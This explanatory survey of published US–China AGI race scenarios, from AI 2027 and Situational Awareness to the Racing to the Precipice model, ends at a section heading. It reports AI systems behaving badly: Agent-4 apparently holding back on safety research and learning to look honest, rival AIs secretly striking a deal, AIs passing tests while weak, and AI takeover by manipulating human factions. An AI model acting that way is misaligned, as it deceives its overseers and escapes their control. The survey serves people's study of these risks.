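# Published scenarios of a US–China confrontation over AGI

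## What these scenarios are and the ideas they rest on

Since 2024, AI researchers, forecasters and technology executives have published accounts of how the United States and China might come into crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some are scenarios in the strict sense, which tell a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future. Others are essays or strategy papers that contain a shorter story. The accounts describe much the same situation, in which two rival states pursue a technology that may give great power to whoever builds it first and that its builders may fail to control. They differ on how the situation ends and what governments should do.

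*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee of government officials and managers of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. In October 2027 the committee meets to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4, the AI that now does most of the company's research. Tests have shown that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as though the undisturbed copies were holding back. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. Opponents of a pause argue that it would give up the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably by physical attack, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and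 another in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

In September 2026, Axios described a milder form of this choice in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It reported that AI leaders saw themselves as caught between slowing down, which might mean falling behind, and pressing ahead, which might mean losing control.

### The main texts and their purposes

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on what he called "the AGI strategic picture" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He extended recent trends in computing power and software to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Axios (2024) found the series useful as a synthesis of what people in Silicon Valley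 were saying to one another, but warned that it relied on a good deal of speculation.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Wang claim that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hold that the great powers are already in this position, and they recommend measures to keep it stable.

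*AI 2027* followed in April 2025 and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy". Several of its writers are professional or prize-winning forecasters, and one, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. It draws on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies. It has two endings, one in which a committee chooses to slow down and one in which the committee chooses to race. It recommends neither as a plan, but says that slowing down is the better choice. Non-specialists read it too, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios in *First look*.

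In July 2026, much the same group, now working as the AI Futures Project, published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, which, according to the project's announcement, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

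These differences of purpose affect how a reader can test each text. A forecast is wrong if events go another way, but a recommendation can still be right if the plan would have worked when tried. *Plan A* does both, recommending the agreement and predicting what would follow from it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario and contributed to the new one, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that America is wise by stipulation, while every other country has to behave believably. A reader could therefore fairly object to China's behaviour in the story, but objecting that no American president would act so sensibly would miss the point.

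The essays of 2024 and the MAIM paper are harder to test in this way because they do not follow their actors month by month, and a plan that stays general can hide a step that would fail. In *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, Larsen (2026) counts them among the proposals that nobody has publicly worked through as a scenario in nearly as much depth as his own group's plan. Larsen has a stake in the comparison, but the description is fair.

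### Basic concepts

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The takeoff is the period between AGI and superintelligence, and it is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years or decades. *AI 2027* describes a very fast takeoff, in which the company announces AGI in July 2027 and superintelligence arrives that December.

Developers can improve AI systems by using more compute, meaning the chips and computing power that train and run AI, or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Training produces a model made up of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a weights file of about three terabytes, which a spy could move out of a data centre in pieces within two hours.

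Nobody can copy chips the way they can copy a model's weights, and only a handful of factories in the world make the best ones, which is why the US uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In the 2025 scenario, these controls and late support from Beijing leave China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, even after smuggling. A state in that position has an obvious motive to steal weights, because doing so gives it the product of compute it does not own.

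Misalignment occurs when an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers instil goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and then judge from the AI's later behaviour whether it learned what they intended. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, with a small part devoted to honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. Because of misalignment, the state that wins the race may not control the AI it has built.

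An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure it with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. In their scenario, the leading company's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September 2027. Aschenbrenner does not use the term, but he estimates that algorithms ordinarily improve by half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and that automated research could deliver five or more orders of magnitude in a year or less. Since that much progress would ordinarily take at least ten years, his estimate implies a multiplier of at least 10.

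The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of recent progress, while the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers. If they would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI systems working a hundred times faster would run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

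The multiplier also explains why a two-month gap can worry the committee so much. At a multiplier of 50, two months of research equal 100 months at the ordinary pace, or more than eight years. The real gap would be smaller if research was already reaching its limits. Even so, on these assumptions, a two-month delay could separate two generations of technology.

At the extreme, such a gap could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser superiority that would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways without neutralizing their nuclear weapons. The distinction matters for any scenario that ends in surrender, because a government that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons still has a means of refusing.

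### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when one state's precautions look like threats to another. The two states can then move towards a fight even if neither wants one. Suppose a government moves its largest data centre underground because it fears sabotage. Its rival cannot tell whether the government only wants to protect the site or intends to finish a superintelligence there undisturbed. Since the site will soon be out of reach, the rival speeds up its own programme and draws up plans to strike before the digging ends. The first government learns of those plans and concludes that it was right to dig.

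Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same logic, that states with no authority above them rely on their own strength for safety, even if they have no desire to dominate. They add that fear of a rival's sudden rise can lead a state to attack preventively, before the rival becomes stronger. Their examples include the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme.

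In *AI 2027*, the pattern appears in August 2027. American officials tighten the chip controls and ask the Pentagon to plan an attack on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Hawks in Beijing see the gap widening and urge action against Taiwan, whose factories still supply most American AI chips.

A related idea, the prisoner's dilemma, often appears in discussion of the race between companies. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), quoted an OpenAI scientist's warning that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is harder to solve than a race driven by fear alone, in which two states would each prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone but race because they cannot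 see what the other is doing. Those states need good inspection and little else. If each would rather win alone, they also need a penalty heavy enough to deter cheating.

The scenarios differ on the main obstacle to an agreement between the two governments. Planned Obsolescence, in *Total research transparency would be nice*, summarises *Plan A* as an arms control deal that frees both countries from worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. This summary treats fear as the main obstacle. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause, but the American company's leaders persuade the President that there is no reason to stop while they are winning, so better inspection would not have changed their minds.

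### The parts of a story and the assumptions behind them

Each scenario has starting assumptions, a move by one side, a response from the rival and an ending. *Plan A* assumes that AI is about to take over AI research. An American president then proposes joint regulation, China accepts, and superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would have. A reader who grants the starting assumption but doubts that China would accept has reason to doubt the ending too. Similarly, the committee's decision in October 2027 looks reasonable or reckless depending on a few background beliefs. Five of these beliefs recur across the scenarios.

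The first is how fast AI improves itself. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, but they think it plausible that this could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. Five years would give diplomats time to negotiate and the committee time for months of further tests. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, sorts its scenarios by whether automated research brings rapid gains or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors control development.

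The scenarios also rest on the idea that a country with a lead in AI could dominate its rivals. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If a lead brought only better products and faster growth, the risk of losing it would hardly be a reason to trust a suspect AI or bomb a data centre.

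The size of the lead matters separately from its value. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be in front, but OpenBrain is only two months ahead and would fall behind if it did the same. *AI 2040* does not expect the leader to be far ahead or to slow down alone.

The scenarios also differ on what China wants. For Aschenbrenner, the survival of the free world is at stake, which leaves little room for compromise with Beijing. Astral Codex Ten presents a China that shares American worries about losing control of AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. These views lead to opposite policies and explain much of the disagreement between the national project of 2024 and the agreement of 2026.

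The last assumption concerns whether each side can check that the other is keeping a deal. The committee hears of a treaty only as a remote possibility. *Plan A* estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a state that hid the rest would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. No two governments have yet attempted such a search.

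## Race stories and race models before 2024

Almost every part of the scenarios published since 2024 has an earlier source. Novelists imagined rival machines during the Cold War, and from 2009 a few researchers worked out why a short lead in AI might matter so much. China became the main rival mostly after 2016.

### Rival machines and rival camps

The British author D. F. Jones set his 1966 novel *Colossus* in the 1990s. The United States of North America hands control of its nuclear arsenal to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. The government expects an unemotional, impregnable machine to make the world safer, and it makes the transfer irreversible. Colossus then announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it. Both governments agree, and the computers are soon exchanging scientific theories too quickly for either side's staff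 to follow.

The two leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link. Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither machine will shoot the missiles down until the leaders restore the connection. The leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands. The scientists who built the machines then try to disable the warheads secretly during routine maintenance. Colossus detects the sabotage and destroys Los Angeles as punishment. Kirkus Reviews (1967) summed up the plot as "a case of man reduced to impotency".

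*AI 2027* has a similar turn, in which the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal. But Jones's governments lose control because they give a computer their missiles, which they could have declined to do. In the recent scenarios, an AI gains power by doing the research that a government needs to stay ahead of its rival, which is much harder to refuse.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, predicted a war between humans over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than the human brain. He published a book called *The Artilect War* in 2005 and restated its argument in a paper of the same name while directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. In the paper, the Cosmists want to build artilects and the Terrans want to stop them. The Terrans know they would lose once artilects existed, so they plan a first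 strike. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves in advance. The conflict begins with assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, then becomes a war that kills billions.

De Garis has little support for that death toll. He extrapolates from the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, and his scenario also requires a world government for the Terrans to seize. His account of the timing, which follows the logic of a preventive attack, has held up better.

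De Garis discusses the United States and China in a single paragraph. He expects China to overtake the United States, and he thinks neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead in designing intelligent robot soldiers. Both countries are therefore on the side of the Cosmists, who favour building advanced AI. Their rivalry explains why nobody stops building it, but the war is between the Cosmists and their opponents. In the later strategy papers, each state both builds AI and has a reason to attack the other's project.

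### Months of lead, generations of technology

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, addressed a dispute over whether governments should slow AI down so that developers had time to make it safe. Some writers wanted this. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some of them cited failed efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how nuclear weapons differ from software as capable as skilled people, which might transform technology too fast for humans to deliberate about it or supervise it.

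Two years later, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison. They thought AI weapons such as drones would not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Their concern was the pace of invention. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use that time to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only a few months behind would then lag by many generations of technology. A lead of one generation would probably not let a state disarm a nuclear power safely, but a lead of many might.

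To assess whether one government could be months or years ahead of others, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first nuclear tests of the first five nuclear powers (1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964). The shortest gap was three years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. This shows that long gaps can occur even when secrets leak, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that several companies develop in parallel and sell to the public.

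The nuclear record was also a poor guide to the risk of accidents. Scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so their political leaders never had to choose between a decisive advantage and a serious risk of global catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong expected leaders to face that choice with AI. They warned that an AI could appear benevolent during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it was stronger. The state that built it first would get most of the benefit, but everyone would share the risk, and the states that were most optimistic or careless about the danger would be the most likely to lead.

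All this gives states a stronger reason to agree on limits than they had with nuclear weapons, but the agreement would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both across whole countries. Governments can impose sanctions after a state breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong saw one way around these problems, in which a power that gained a decisive advantage from early AI systems would use it to enforce safety rules on everyone and proceed slowly from there. Aschenbrenner later gave this role to the United States, arguing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that only American leadership offers a realistic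 path to a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence.

The idea of a government takeover of private AI research also predates 2024. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that cites Shulman's 2009 paper, predicts that the US military would at some point confiscate a leading project "from Google or Goldman Sachs", unless the military was already secretly ahead. The essay allows for exceptions, such as an intelligence explosion that came before officials noticed, or developers who stayed hidden or moved to a country where no government could take them over.

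### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Shulman and Armstrong had described a trade-off between safety and speed. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they then published a mathematical model of it in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only that team's safety level affects the risk, since its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

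The value of *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is high, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners on safety gains them little. When *µ* is near zero, cutting corners almost entirely determines who wins, and every team abandons safety altogether.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values of *e*, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

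In a first example, two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/1.5. Each extra win is worth *s* to the team, because it places no value on a rival's success and its own AI works with probability *s*. The gain is therefore *εs*/1.5. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, a loss of *ε*/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. The general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

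Now suppose that the teams' actual capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. What they know about this changes how they behave:

- If they know nothing, both choose 0.75. The stronger team wins and the risk is 25 per cent.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium with these values is for each to set its safety at half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker one 0.45. The stronger team still wins, but the risk is now 40 per cent.
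- If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can afford only as much caution as its lead allows. The rule is *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the gap between the top two teams. Here the gap is 0.3, so the risk is 70 per cent.

The last rule follows from the weaker team's ability to win by cutting safety. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.7. The weaker team could beat that by dropping its own safety just below 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20 per cent chance of success instead of a defeat, which it values at zero. The stronger team prevents this by cutting its own safety to 0.3, at which point the weaker team would gain nothing by undercutting it.

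Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. Averaged over every possible draw, with *µ* still at 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against several rivals. With enmity at *e* = 0.5 and the importance of capability at *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

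The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and at full enmity they are least safe when they know everything. At lower enmity the order of the last two columns can reverse, as the bottom row shows. Their practical advice was mostly about enmity and the number of teams. They suggested building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects.

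The committee in *AI 2027* is close to the model's case of full information because it knows that DeepCent is two months behind. In the model, a small, known lead leaves the least room for caution. A theft of weights would reduce that room further by narrowing the lead.

The result on information does not necessarily count against inspections, because it concerns information about capability, while a treaty mainly needs information about conduct. A team that could see its rival's safety level, and rely on it, might agree to raise its own. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements but do not model them. Unlike the officials in the recent scenarios, the teams in their model cannot steal, attack or bargain. The teams also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, whereas the officials argue over the danger because they do not know it.

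### Decisive strategic advantage and the nuclear monopoly

The model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined what its owner could do with that power. He called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and the later scenarios took the idea from him. He then asked whether a project with such a lead would use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

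Bostrom's precedent was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thought that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then, or could have achieved one, and he described two ways it might have used the bomb to secure lasting control. One was to threaten a nuclear first strike, and carry it out if necessary, against any country that began its own nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated such a policy. The other was to trade the monopoly for strong international control. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote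 the Soviet Union and its allies. The committee in *AI 2027* hears of much the same two options.

Bostrom explains why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take control, giving reasons that apply to human organisations in general. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a small chance of a vast gain. Leaders observe moral limits and are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because if sixty people out of a hundred can disenfranchise the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the other twenty-five. Conquest by nuclear war would also have been almost unthinkably destructive.

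Bostrom argued that these restraints might not bind a superintelligent AI, because it might value resources without limit, see the consequences more clearly, and have no internal factions to fear. Even for a human government, a large enough technological lead would remove many of the drawbacks of using it. He thought a first strike would be far more tempting to a country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He concluded that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely than past powers to use that advantage.

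The book's readers debated the precedent in an online reading group, in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One reader proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year of its monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that bombing a few more cities would probably have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. This is a good objection, and it suggests that a monopoly on a powerful weapon is not a decisive advantage when the weapon is scarce and the opponent is large. Another participant, Paul Christiano, doubted that a very productive AI company could keep its gains. He thought it was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to conquer anyone.

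About five years after the original exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, added a comment to the same discussion. He wrote that an AI takeover might look like the outbreak of a third world war between human factions, rather than a war of robots against humans. The AI might advise one faction or manipulate events behind the scenes, and be in control when the fighting ended.

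### How China became the rival

The teams in the 2013 model have no nationality. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. That July, China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

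In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Lee argued that the main discoveries behind modern AI had already been made and that success now depended on applying them. He thought this would favour China, with its abundant data, aggressive entrepreneurs and supportive government. The contest he described was mainly commercial, and nothing in it depended on one side arriving a few months before the other. He worried more about unemployment than about war or superintelligence.

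American officials described the rivalry as a matter of national security. In 2018, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips and to coordinate with its allies on controls on chipmaking equipment.

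Novelists had meanwhile returned to great-power war, with China as the opponent. In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), P. W. Singer and August Cole describe a Chinese attack on Hawaii that succeeds partly because the Americans depend on compromised Chinese-made chips. They support the technology in the story with hundreds of endnotes, which is unusual for a thriller. In *2034* (2021), Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, a retired admiral, describe an encounter in the South China Sea that escalates until both governments have used nuclear weapons on cities. Neither plot involves AGI, but both books, like the later scenarios, follow a crisis decision by decision, showing at each point how the other government would respond.

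In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to this way of talking about AI. They thought that race rhetoric could do harm even if no race was under way, because it discourages cooperation and careful debate about safety, and that it might help to start a race. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives one way to express this worry. If officials come to see a rival's success as a catastrophe, *e* rises, which increases the risk of an actual catastrophe.

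### *What 2026 looks like*

The closest ancestor of the recent scenarios is a blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written for a workshop on "vignettes", which are short, detailed histories of the future. Kokotajlo started with an account of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 taking the previous years as given. He complained that most writers start from the ending and arrange events to reach it. By working forwards, he hoped to find out which events would follow from the ones before.

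At several points he found his own story implausible but could not think of anything better, and he expected real events to depart from it quickly. He asked anyone who later pointed out the differences to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had been more accurate.

Most of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is about chatbots, propaganda and the market for AI products, with little about geopolitics. By 2024 the United States and China are in "a full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. This barely slows hardware progress, partly because AI now helps to design the chips. That year, the Chinese Communist Party is pleased with its progress in assimilating Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and privately brings forward the date by which it expects to annex Taiwan safely. By 2026 the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, including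 one under the Chinese Communist Party and another under Putin. The scenario does not include stolen weights, a national project or negotiations between the two governments. Kokotajlo correctly predicted the chip controls but dated them too late. The United States imposed them in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten points out in *Introducing AI 2027*.

He had meant to continue the story to some final outcome. In a later comment he explained that his draft for 2027 ended with AI taking over, that he found this part difficult and confusing to write, and that he had posted the earlier years without it. He thought many readers had accepted the story without noticing how close to a takeover it already was. *AI 2027* later continued the story.

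### What was new after 2024

Kokotajlo used dates in 2021 and gave a figure of about 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest training run of 2024. Later scenarios also connected dates and compute to the decisions of particular governments. Shulman and Armstrong wrote of a lead of a few months without saying when it might occur or who would hold it, while Aschenbrenner gave both a country and a date.

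*AI 2027* turns the gap that Armstrong and colleagues called *Δ* into DeepCent's two-month lag, and gives causes for it that a critic can examine, including China's share of the world's AI compute. Their model sets *s*, the level of safety precautions, with a formula that gives one answer for each set of numbers. In *AI 2027*, a committee decides this by a vote that could go either way.

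## The national project in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner presents his scenario mainly in three chapters of *Situational Awareness*. *Lock Down the Labs* covers the theft of American AI research, *The Free World Must Prevail* covers the contest with China, and *The Project* covers the government effort that he expects to decide that contest. Together, the chapters describe a dated chain of events, each dependent on the one before, but without characters or a month-by-month plot.

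### The chain of events

The scenario starts with AGI in about 2027. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) breaks down the calculation behind this date. Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add the equivalent of another half. Further gains come from techniques that get more out of a trained model, such as having it reason in steps. The total gain from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to 2027 is about five orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner expects this to produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Critics dispute the date, but the later steps of the argument do not depend on that particular year.

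AI systems then take over AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million of them making ten years' progress in one year. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Aschenbrenner compares the military effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap between the two sides at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence too, for example by finding hidden submarines and sabotaging missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

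China begins behind but has two ways to catch up. One is to build faster. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, and in the past decade China has added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The other is to steal the weights of finished models, or the "algorithmic secrets" that make training more efficient. He thinks these secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and that someone could pass them on in an hour-long call. He argues that Chinese companies have the practical skill to use them because they already train large models, though some people object that a thief would lack that skill.

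Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. He argues that China could then start its own, even if it had been far behind, and that the United States would have to race through its intelligence explosion or risk Chinese domination.

In Aschenbrenner's account, the mood in Washington darkens in 2026 or 2027. By then someone has given a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, such as helping a novice make a bioweapon, and investigators may have found Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. He compares this shift to the spring of 2020, when American officials went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting the country and spending trillions of dollars. Between late 2026 and 2028, the government starts an effort he calls The Project. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, Congress pays for chips and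 power, and the leading companies merge their work, at least nominally by choice. He pictures a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The researchers need not become government employees.

If The Project keeps the United States well ahead, its leaders can pause for some months to make sure their systems are safe. Once an American victory is certain, they offer China and other rivals a deal. The United States promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals accept safety rules and give up their own superintelligence projects.

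### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that no government will leave a start-up in charge of superintelligence. He calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive", but in the same chapter he also argues that a government project is the only sane option, and he makes recommendations at almost every step.

| Subject | What he predicts | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
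| Laboratory secrets | Without better security, key breakthroughs leak to China within 12 to 24 months | Tighten security at once, even if research slows |
| Government | A national project starts between late 2026 and 2028 | Start early, and have the Senate confirm the main officials |
| Allies | A coalition of democracies forms | Pool research with close allies, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb |
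| Agreement with China | Any deal made during a close race is unstable | Offer terms once victory is clear |

The prediction of a national project could come true even if the recommendation to start one is bad. Aschenbrenner allows for this, since he thinks a project is inevitable but does not assume it will be competent. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was in the early years of the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant.

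*The AI guys meet national security*, written the week after the essay appeared, criticised its political forecast, arguing that Aschenbrenner was imagining a "political singularity" as fantastical as the technological one. A trillion-dollar cluster would need permits, environmental approval and protection from antitrust law, and the critic saw no reason why a polarised country would suddenly drop these obstacles. The response to Covid partly answers this objection by showing that Congress can spend trillions quickly in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that the government can merge rival companies and run the result for years. Lawfare, which covers national security law, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

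The good outcome in *Situational Awareness* depends on the claim that a government takeover would give the United States a wide lead. A correct forecast of the takeover would not show that this causal claim is true.

### What a wide lead is for

Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead over China with a two-month lead. If safety tests on a new system give ambiguous results, its developers may want to delay the next training run by three months. With a two-year lead they could do so and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead the delay could let China pass them, and he expects they would keep racing with no margin for safety.

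Aschenbrenner argues that a wide lead would also give the United States bargaining power. He expects China to accept terms only when it knows that it cannot win, and he calls the idea of a safety treaty before then "fanciful" because the gains from cheating would be too large. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme could not have changed the balance much. A secret AI programme could change the balance completely if a lead of a few months is decisive.

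Armstrong and colleagues' model also makes caution depend on the size of the lead, but Aschenbrenner adds the danger of an attack. He writes in a footnote that there will be a limited time before someone gains a permanent lead, with a big incentive to disable the enemy's clusters before then. The critic in *The AI guys meet national security* similarly inferred that a first strike comes back into consideration if superintelligence makes its owner immune to nuclear attack.

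The timing of the offer to China is therefore a problem, because China has the most to gain from attacking when American victory becomes clear and its time to attack is running out. Aschenbrenner sees this and hopes the offer itself will prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But China would have to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it with little risk to itself. He offers no guarantee beyond the hope that America's democratic allies would check its use of power.

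Situational Awareness models the later settlement on nuclear agreements that gave countries access to civilian technology in return for giving up the bomb. Dubach objects that nuclear controls worked because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit. This does not rule out a settlement, but its inspectors would probably have to control chips, because they could not recall leaked secrets.

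### What security would cost

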